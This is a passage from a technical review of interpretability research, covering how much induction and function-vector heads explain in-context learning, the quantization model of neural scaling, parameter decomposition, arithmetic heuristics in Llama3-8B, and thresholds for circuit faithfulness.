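Ablating the function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet the token-loss difference gives all the credit to the induction heads.

Real models show a similar pattern. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with the exclusions on models of up to 3 billion parameters. The loss added by ablating function-vector heads leveled off soon after the first few tokens, while the loss added by ablating induction heads kept growing along the passage. In their standard 3-billion-parameter model, with 9% of heads ablated, function-vector heads still mattered more for predicting late tokens, but ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

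Kapl and colleagues also found that few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference shrank. The difference shrank because the models improved faster on early tokens than on late ones, so by that measure they were getting worse at in-context learning.

The other part of the explanation is that ordinary text repeats itself so much. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters in the usual way and another without any direct reward for copying. The second model's training ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the passage, which was 31.7% of all tokens. This model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the standard model's. In a check early in training, ignoring the loss on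 the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on repetition.

They then tested both models on 34 tasks that call for an answer by some rule other than copying, such as naming the capital of a country, with five worked examples:

| Average accuracy | Standard training | Copying not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Prompts whose examples never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

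The model that rarely copied did about as well as the standard model on ordinary prompts and better on prompts where copying couldn't help. Some of the standard model's few-shot accuracy therefore came from copying answers that happened to be in the examples, so few-shot accuracy doesn't measure a single skill either.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, rose suddenly in the standard model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse during training in the other model. When Şahin and colleagues used only passages in which copying couldn't predict the 50th or the 500th token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models scored about the same. They conclude that the usual token-loss difference mostly reflects copying.

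### Training and architecture change the share

The share due to induction heads also varies between models that have learned from similar data. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing copying exercises into training. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They put exercises before about half of the texts at first and reduced that proportion to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps with or without the exercises.

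They then ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and recorded the relative change in average accuracy on 19 simple few-shot tasks:

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With exercises: induction heads | With exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
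| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained on natural text alone depended most on their induction heads. In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but the models depended on them less. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created spare copying heads that can stand in for one another. A head can therefore show the full behavior of an induction head without being necessary for the capability.

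The evidence has some weaknesses. Ablating random heads improved one model's accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text formed induction heads in earlier layers and with higher scores, and it also depended on them more. Sabry and Belz also didn't exclude function-vector heads from the ablation, so some of the damage may have come from heads that perform both functions.

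Kapl and colleagues instead varied the architecture, training a standard, a grown and a looped model on the same 100 billion tokens. The grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them until it reaches full depth, after which the copies learn separately. The looped model runs some of its layers more than once on each input. All three process text through the equivalent of 36 layers.

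In the standard, grown and looped models, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. Ablating larger numbers of induction heads reduced both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, this is likely because growing it copied induction heads along with layers. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference between architectures could be chance.

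### Existence

Function-vector heads are evidence that in-context learning is real when it is measured by few-shot accuracy, and induction heads are evidence that it is real when it is measured by the token-loss difference. Further evidence for induction heads is that one-layer models also gained the capability when their architecture was changed so that a single layer could form these heads.

Ablating induction heads in a larger model hurts few-shot performance no more than ablating random heads. This shows that the model can do these tasks without induction heads, but they may still contribute when it runs normally. Function-vector heads might make up for the loss, as backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit.

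### Unity

The best case for a single mechanism comes from how the heads develop during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the reverse transition. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared.

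Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, a simple mechanism that helps a model find a better one. That conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention is divided among more functions. In that case, function-vector heads with little induction behavior should matter less, but ablating them substantially hurt performance.

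Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training, and Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. Function-vector heads still developed when training didn't reward copying, and they still mattered for few-shot tasks. The model trained this way also acquired its few-shot ability at about the same time as the standard model. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that induction heads aren't a necessary first step. The model still had some induction heads, the main results came from one training run, and neither model was good at the tasks.

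Even if the first conjecture is true, it only weakly supports the unity claim. Heads with a common origin can end up with different functions, and a mechanism that replaces another during training is still a second mechanism. The argument would be much stronger if fully trained function-vector heads still worked by matching and copying.

The best argument that in-context learning is more than one ability is that, in the same model and with the same ablations, the heads that matter more for few-shot accuracy matter less for the token-loss difference. If one mechanism produced both, ablating it should reduce both. But the token-loss difference is a subtraction that could cancel much of the damage from ablating function-vector heads, which could produce some of this split even if there were only one ability. The results from Şahin and colleagues are better evidence for separate abilities, because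 their training method greatly reduced copying and left the ability to answer by rule intact.

Function-vector heads may also be of more than one kind. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) tested three Pythia models on prompts that label pairs of numbers "A" or "B" according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum is above 7. Among the heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one model, ablating the supporting heads lowered the right label's score relative to the wrong one's by 0.25, while ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Ablating both left it unchanged, so someone who tested only the whole group would have concluded that it did nothing.

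That model was right only 54.6% of the time before any ablation, when guessing gives 50%, so these heads may show little about how a model behaves when it has learned the rule. Wang also chose the heads with a different test from Yin and Steinhardt's, and the two sets of heads may not fully overlap. The result is still a reason not to assume that "function-vector heads" share one mechanism because they pass one test.

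### Boundaries

Induction heads are active outside in-context learning as most people understand it. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, they pass on the position of a repeated name. The boundary claim also fails because some in-context tasks, such as giving capitals or translations that don't appear in the prompt, require something other than copying.

In tasks that do depend on repetition, induction heads can account for nearly all of the capability. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences of random tokens where the right next token depends on a wider pattern. For example, the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" might appear in random order. The token after "c" is "a" in one block and "b" in another, so copying whatever followed "c" last time often fails.

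They found two kinds of induction head in models from the Qwen2.5 family. Static heads, in earlier layers, attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Adaptive heads, in later layers, learned over the sequence to attend to the tokens that had followed it in the same kind of block. In an ordinary sentence mentioning both San Antonio and San Francisco, an adaptive head also attended more to the city that fit the context, while a static head attended about equally to both.

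Saanum and colleagues then ablated a head that attends to the previous token in the layer before one of the adaptive heads. The adaptive head still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but mostly lost its preference for the right kind of block. The two-step circuit therefore seems to be part of a longer one, and the earlier heads supply more than the identity of the previous token.

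How much induction heads explain varies enormously between behaviors that people have called in-context learning:

| Behavior | Models | Effect of ablating induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting random tokens in nested patterns (Saanum and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy fell to chance |
| Labeling letter patterns after ten examples (Crosbie and Shutova) | Llama-3-8B | Lost 77% of the accuracy above chance with 1% of heads ablated, and 96% with 3% |
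| Predicting late tokens better than early ones (Yin and Steinhardt) | Above 345 million parameters | More than for function-vector heads, by a margin that shrinks with size |
| Few-shot language tasks, function-vector heads spared (Yin and Steinhardt) | Above 1 billion parameters | About the same as for random heads |

These studies measured different behaviors and also ablated heads differently. Only Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, and Saanum and colleagues set the ablated heads to zero instead of an average. The fairest comparisons keep the model and the ablation fixed and change only the measure. When Yin and Steinhardt did this, the kind of head that mattered more changed. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal in all three of their architectures, though the size of the effects varied. A percentage attributed to induction heads therefore means very little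 unless the behavior is specified.

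## Capabilities as many small mechanisms

Induction heads account for nearly all of one behavior called in-context learning and almost none of another. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's abilities come from a very long list of small, separate skills. Under their theory, such results would be ordinary, because a capability with a familiar name may depend on one of these skills or on thousands.

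They call these skills quanta, by analogy with Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum is an indivisible module that provides one basic skill, such as recalling a fact or running an algorithm.

### From use frequencies to a scaling law

The theory tries to reconcile two observations. As networks grow, their average loss falls smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. Michaud and colleagues explain both with three hypotheses:

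1. Many prediction problems break down into separate quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and larger networks get further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which the data call for the quanta follow a power law.

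To derive the scaling law, number the quanta from the most to the least used. The probability that a randomly chosen token calls for the kth quantum is:

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each token calls for exactly one quantum, and that the loss on a token is b if the network hasn't learned its quantum and a if it has. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of:

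Lₙ = a + (b − a) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

Approximating the sum in brackets with an integral gives n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)), so the avoidable loss, Lₙ − a, falls as n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's number of parameters, N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. The smooth loss curve is an average over a huge number of small jumps.

If the theory is right, we can infer how quickly the hidden use frequencies fall down the list from the rate at which loss falls with model size, which is easy to measure. Michaud and colleagues measured the exponent of 0.083, used earlier to convert losses into model sizes, in six Pythia models. They left out a seventh, the largest, because it didn't fit the curve. With this exponent, the frequencies should fall as k^−1.083.

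### How much the most-used quanta could explain

In this simple version, every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount, b − a, on each token that requires it, so the kth quantum's share of the total possible loss reduction is pₖ. With α = 0.083, the first quantum accounts for about 8% of the reduction and the first ten for about 22%. It takes roughly 2,400 quanta to reach half of the reduction and about 630 billion to reach 90%.

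If these numbers are right, no single mechanism could explain much of general language prediction. Only three quanta would each supply more than 2% of the loss reduction on ordinary text, so a low percentage there would be weak evidence against a mechanism. The quantum ranked 1,000th would supply about 0.0045% of the loss reduction on ordinary text but all of it on tokens that require that quantum. A narrow skill could therefore depend on one mechanism even though general prediction depends on billions.

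But the calculation is very sensitive to the exponent, and fits that allow for unavoidable loss tend to give exponents above 0.083. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula based on the same theory to models of five sizes trained on four amounts of text, which gives an α of about 0.143. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Physics of Skill Learning* that the published exponent for model size was about 0.34 for the models in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study.

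| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.143 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share supplied by the first quantum | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| Share supplied by the first ten | 22% | 34% | 63% |
| Quanta needed for half | 2,400 | about 70 | 4 |
| Quanta needed for 90% | 630 billion | about 6 million | about 500 |

With the largest exponent, a researcher who understood ten mechanisms would understand most of what a model gains by learning, but with the smallest, about a fifth of it.

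The assumption that each quantum reduces the loss equally whenever the network uses it also affects the estimate, but in the opposite direction. Michaud and colleagues consider a version in which a network that lacks a quantum has a loss of −log pₖ on the tokens that need it, as if it predicted them from their frequency alone, and a loss of zero once it has learned the quantum. Rare quanta then reduce the loss more per use. The first quantum's share falls from 8% to 1.3% with α = 0.083, and from 28% to 8% with α = 0.34. In most of these versions, no single mechanism explains much of general prediction, but the theory doesn't determine exactly how much.

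### A task built from 500 small ones

Michaud and colleagues first checked that learning of this kind can produce a smooth scaling law. They built a task whose inputs are strings of 600 bits. One of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects three of the remaining 100. The network has to predict whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Each of the first 500 bits therefore defines a subtask, and the researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with frequencies that follow a power law with α = 0.4.

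On any one subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops happened at different times for different subtasks, so the average loss fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The task satisfies the hypotheses by design, so this result shows only that the explanation could work. Even on this task, loss fell faster with training steps than the theory predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29, because the rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

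### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

The results for language models were less tidy. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens and tracked how the loss on each token changed with model size. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size. They call these tokens monogenic, meaning that the prediction depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes. They interpret these tokens as polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to the prediction.

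The percentages above assume that each token calls for one quantum, which on this reading is false for most tokens. Quanta that improve the same prediction may also interact, which brings back the problem of dividing credit. The table is best read as a rough guide to how small each quantum's share of the credit could be.

Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size. They say several runs with different random starting points would show whether the average loss on such a token really drops sharply.

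They then tried to find the quanta themselves, by grouping tokens that the model seems to predict in the same way. They used gradients. A token's gradient records how its loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. If the same part of the network produces two predictions, the gradients for both should be large in that part and point in similar directions. The procedure was:

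1. Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts confidently and correctly, with a loss below 0.1.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. Group the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, for example into 400 clusters.

Many of the clusters made sense. One contained predictions of different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, though usually for a consistent reason. A later run on a model trained on children's stories produced a cluster for "time" after "Once upon a" and another for the comma after phrases like "A few moments later".

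Before clustering, the researchers removed tokens that the model could predict by copying, which they identified as tokens completing a three-token sequence already in the text. They did this partly because such tokens are very common and partly because their method had trouble grouping them together. That trouble is notable because this kind of copying, called induction, is one of the best-documented mechanisms in language models. Either the method is too crude to group the tokens predicted by a mechanism that works on many different tokens, or the model predicts those tokens in more than one way.

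If use frequencies follow the predicted power law, the cluster sizes should too, and the slope of size against rank on logarithmic axes should be about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24 for clusters ranked 100 to 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this estimate at 0.2 or more and describe the two slopes as very roughly compatible. On their bit-string task, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

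This is weak support, because a slope of −1.24 with an uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44, which covers every column of the table. The clustering is therefore consistent with half of the loss reduction coming from four quanta or from millions.

### Smooth curves and artifacts of measurement

The most basic objection is that learning may not come in discrete steps. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that sudden jumps in ability can be artifacts of how researchers score a model. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80% to 90% to 98%, its score on whole answers goes from 11% to 35% to 82%, which makes a gradual improvement look sudden.

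This objection doesn't apply directly to the Pythia results, because the loss on a single token is not an all-or-nothing score, but a broader form of it does. Most tokens improve gradually, which the theory explains by treating them as polygenic. Almost any smooth curve could come from enough small jumps, so the loss curves alone can hardly refute the hypothesis.

Michaud and colleagues concede much of this. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler. They also note that larger networks may do things differently from smaller ones instead of adding new quanta to the same list. In that case, the point at which a token's loss drops would not show how many mechanisms produce the prediction.

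Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, and Xu and colleagues tested a formula that builds on it. The usual formula for loss, from the Chinchilla study, adds one term for model size and another for the amount of data, which implies that extra text reduces the loss equally in small and large models. In the quantization model, size and data both limit how many quanta a network can learn, so extra text should help a large model more. Xu and colleagues found that it did in models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained repeatedly on the same text.

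They fitted the formulas to the runs with up to 300 million tokens of distinct text, then predicted the loss with 400 million. The typical error was 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.015 for the quantization formula, which has one fewer adjustable number. A version with one more number, which controls how sharply the limit switches between size and data, had an error of 0.006. These results favor the theory's account of how size and data combine, but they don't test whether skills are discrete, since a smooth process could follow the same formula.

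### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model assumes that quanta are independent and that networks learn them in an order set by how often each is needed in the data. Liu and colleagues found two ways these assumptions fail in small networks.

Liu and colleagues first trained a network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common task. They attribute this to competition between the tasks. While the common task still produces large gradients, it controls the direction in which most parameters move, so the network learns the rare task quickly only once those gradients shrink.

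In the other experiment, the tasks depended on one another. The first task was to say whether the first two bits of a string contained an odd number of ones. The second was to do the same for the next two bits, and the third was to do it for all four bits together. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the other two. When the researchers changed the third task to use four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. The network had probably learned the original third task by combining its answers to the first two.

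If the network builds the third skill out of the first two, ablating the parts behind the first also ruins the third. The coverage shares then add up to more than 100%, as they did for two attention heads that work only together. Michaud and colleagues suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some require others.

Some of the theory survives these experiments. The simplest model that Liu and colleagues propose, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another, predicts the same relation between loss and model size as the quantization model. The two models differ on how loss falls with training steps. With an exponent of 0.34 for model size, the quantization model predicts 0.25 for steps and the one-after-another model predicts 0.34. The original Chinchilla fit was 0.28, and a later reanalysis of the same data gave 0.37, so the evidence doesn't clearly favor either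 model.

A more serious problem appears when a network has more skills to learn than it has room for, so skills share parameters and interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 skills, making the frequency of the kth skill proportional to 1/k. The quantization model predicts a loss exponent of zero for these frequencies, but the simulated exponent was about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. Inferring the frequencies from the loss curve would then be misleading. An exponent of 0.34 implies that the top skill has 28% of the total, but its true share in this simulation is about 13%.

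### One function or many

It is also unclear why the use frequencies should follow a power law. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, offers an explanation based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join points into clusters. Brill models the possible inputs as points on a grid and links two neighbors if the same function can handle both. Each cluster is then a subtask that a network can learn as a unit.

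If links are sparse, the clusters are small and separate. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and the list of clusters ranked by size behaves like the list of quanta. At higher densities, one giant cluster contains most of the data, so a single function describes most of the task. Loss still falls as a power law in that case, because a larger network can approximate that function more finely.

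A power law in the loss is therefore compatible with a vast number of mechanisms or with one dominant mechanism that keeps getting more accurate. Even for separate clusters, Brill treats skill as a matter of degree, not as something a network either has or lacks. A larger network models each cluster's function more precisely, and it starts on smaller clusters as its models of the large ones improve. Brill tested the theory only on artificial data sets, and the link to real text is still a conjecture.

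### Splitting the weights

Grouping tokens by their gradients puts each token in only one group, which fits poorly if most tokens are polygenic. Parameter decomposition can look for several mechanisms on the same input. It splits up a network's weights, the numbers the network computes with, whereas sparse autoencoders re-express its activations.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two early versions of parameter decomposition. Attribution-based parameter decomposition writes the network as a sum of components, each as large as the network, and keeps only the most influential components on each input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses much simpler components and trains a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input.

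Bushnaq and colleagues, whose replacement losses for a model with 67 million parameters came up earlier, extended the method to a complete small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v and adds that amount in the direction u. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. For every token, another network gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1. Training then imposes four requirements:

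- The pieces, together with a small correction, add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible are important on each token.
- The model's output stays nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are partly or wholly removed, in any combination.
- Pieces that are important on many tokens incur a penalty, which encourages the method to split a piece that does two jobs.

Nobody can test every combination of removals, so training uses random ones and ones chosen to do as much harm as possible.

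The method could use up to 38,912 pieces across the model's 24 weight matrices, and it used about 10,000. An average token depends on 205 of these, so an average piece is important on about one token in 50. Of the 205, 92 are in the last of the four layers. Pieces in the attention layers typically spread across several heads. In one case, two pieces work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Most studies of in-context learning use single attention heads as the unit, but these may often be the wrong unit for counting mechanisms.

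The figure of 205 is not a count of quanta, because each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and a mechanism that passes through several matrices has several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a procedure for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely used it, because the separate pieces were usually easy enough to interpret. The opposite error also seemed to occur in some decompositions, where some single pieces served two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along v or in the opposite direction.

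The method also assumes part of what the quantization model asserts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, and they say that otherwise nobody could split it into working parts. A decomposition that failed badly would count against this assumption. Theirs works moderately well, but a long enough search for harmful removals breaks it. A useful next step would be to count how often each piece matters and check whether the counts follow a power law, which would test the third hypothesis more directly than clusters of gradients can.

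### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of how finely one ability can divide into mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues used a sum, "2534 + 7261 =", as an example of text that a model can continue correctly only if it can do a particular computation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for that computation in four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama3-8B. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token.

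Activation patching revealed a circuit for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state at that position could recover the answer only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 across the four operations when the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. This score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit of any token, so it isn't the percentage of answers the circuit got right. If the right answer had a logit of 24 and a wrong one had 25, the ratio would be 0.96, and the model would give the wrong answer.

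They then looked inside the feed-forward layers, which consist of thousands of neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons follow rules that a person can describe. One neuron, for example, activates on subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain range.

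A language model can do arithmetic by combining simple rules, none of which gives the answer alone. Suppose one group of neurons boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers from 140 to 165, and a third boosts answers that end in 8. For "226 − 68 =", 158 is the only answer that all three groups boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They place it between a general algorithm, which would work for any numbers, and memorization of separate sums.

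An automatic test classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as following at least one of these rules. The test counted a neuron as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts the rule covers met a threshold of 0.6. The researchers chose the rules by inspecting neurons. The 91% therefore measures how many of these neurons fit recognizable patterns, not how much of the model's arithmetic the rules explain.

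The ablations are better evidence for that. The researchers set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero at a time and retested the model. On problems to which the rule applies, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems. The model thus kept more than two-thirds of its accuracy even on the problems where the rule should matter most. This was because some neurons failed to respond to problems that their rule covers, and because each problem drew on several types of rule, so the others often still produced the right answer.

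When the researchers instead removed neurons chosen for each problem from all the rules that apply to it, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. Removing the combination causes the damage, so arithmetic in these models looks polygenic in the quantization model's terms.

The model's mistakes also fit this picture. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push toward the right answer was not strong enough, though the difference was slight. Knowing which mechanisms apply to a problem is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will solve it.

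The rules also accumulated over time. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals from training step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they tested at which it was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final set of neurons formed gradually, whereas a single quantum of arithmetic should have arrived in one step. At each point, neurons that would last to the end supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, different method.

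The quanta are hard to identify here. If a quantum can't be divided, arithmetic as a whole isn't one, and the candidates are the separate rules or even the neurons that carry them out. The number of mechanisms then depends on how finely we divide the capability. It is also unclear how far the result generalizes. The models read whole numbers as single tokens, which rules out the digit-by-digit methods people learn at school, and Nikankin and colleagues say that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

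As in Li and Subramani's comparison of components and neurons, the boundaries of the ability depend on the level of detail. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all use the same few attention heads and the same feed-forward layers. But about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are important for that operation alone, and the researchers ended up treating the four operations as four circuits.

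## Standards for saying a mechanism explains enough

Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit for arithmetic with a faithfulness of 0.96. Some researchers would accept that score and others would reject it, because the field has not agreed on how much a mechanism must explain. The standards that people use or propose include a fixed percentage, statistical tests, mathematical proofs and criteria from philosophy, and each can lead to the wrong conclusion in some cases.

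### Fixed pass marks

The simplest standard is a minimum faithfulness score, and about 80% is a common choice. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance on a task, allowing up to 5% of the model's edges. They chose a high threshold because it "gives us confidence" that a circuit captures most of the mechanisms the model uses. They add that nobody has a definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

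In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) required a circuit to score between 99% and 101%, where 100% means that its logit difference matches the model's. This definition explains why the band is centered on 100%, but not why it is two points wide. The researchers studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect mistakes in worked solutions to addition problems. They ranked each model's edges by estimated effect, started with the top 100, added 20 at a time, and stopped at the first circuit that scored inside the band. Each circuit had between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total.

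The two marks can give different results for the same edges. In one of the models, 49 edges were in both the circuit for detecting a wrong sum and the circuit for detecting a wrong final answer. On their own, these edges scored 78.6% on wrong sums and 82.5% on wrong final answers. With a pass mark of 80%, they would explain how the model detects wrong final answers but not wrong sums, and with the stricter band they would explain neither. The scores varied by five to seven points between sentence templates, so the gap between the two scores means very little.

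A band two points wide may also be too narrow given how much scores vary between prompts. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders rescored the indirect-object circuit, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 points. If scores vary that much in Bertolazzi and colleagues' test, an average over their 1,000 test pairs would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. A circuit with a true score of exactly 100% would then miss the band about four times in ten. And because the search tests one circuit after another on the same pairs, it can stop at a circuit that scored within the band by chance.

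In both studies, the threshold determines when the search stops. Meeting it shows how many edges the search needed, but not whether an explanation of what those edges do is correct.

The choice of mark can even reverse a comparison. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of GPT-2 small, one in the usual way and one adversarially, on inputs altered to raise its loss. Both copies solved the indirect-object task more than 99% of the time. The number of edges their circuits needed depended on the target:

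| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, standard training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Edges, adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the ties are approximate. At 95%, the standard model's circuit contains half of the network's 32,491 edges, so it would be odd to call it a small mechanism. Elimadi sensibly reports several targets instead of one, but also sets another pass mark by treating anything below 85% as too unfaithful to be a circuit.

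Raising the pass mark would not solve the problem, because the worse of two equally large circuits can score higher on faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found this in 13% to 24% of pairs from four automatic discovery methods, depending on the method. For every such pair, at some pass mark, the worse circuit would pass and the better one would fail. The mistakes may often be small, since in a separate test on edited versions of known circuits, the wrongly favored circuit was on average only one to four points worse when the ablation used values from other prompts.

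*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a good argument for a fixed threshold, which is that researchers who set one before the analysis can't quietly weaken a claim that fails to meet it. But this argument works equally well for 70% and 95%. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) estimates that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in a behavior. Variance explained isn't the same quantity as a share of the logit difference, but the estimate suggests that 80% may be popular partly because good circuits can just about reach it.

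### Testing a circuit against an ideal

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the pass mark with statistical tests. The circuit hypothesis is that language models carry out their capabilities through small subnetworks. If a proposed circuit were exactly such a subnetwork, it should pass three tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to score higher than the full model as to score lower. Shi and colleagues allowed the share of prompts on which it scores higher to lie between 40% and 60%.
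- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge changes the circuit's score more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed edges from those paths.

They tested six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers with a known algorithm, and both passed everything. The other four came from trained models:

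| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit scored higher) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, two-layer model | Fails (3%) | Passes | Passes |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fails (24%) | Fails | Fails |
| Greater than, GPT-2 small | Fails (7%) | Fails | Fails |
| Python arguments, four-layer model | Fails (10%) | Fails | Unclear |

None of the four circuits passed the equivalence test, one passed independence, and one or two passed minimality. The minimality count is uncertain because the main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges met the standard. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

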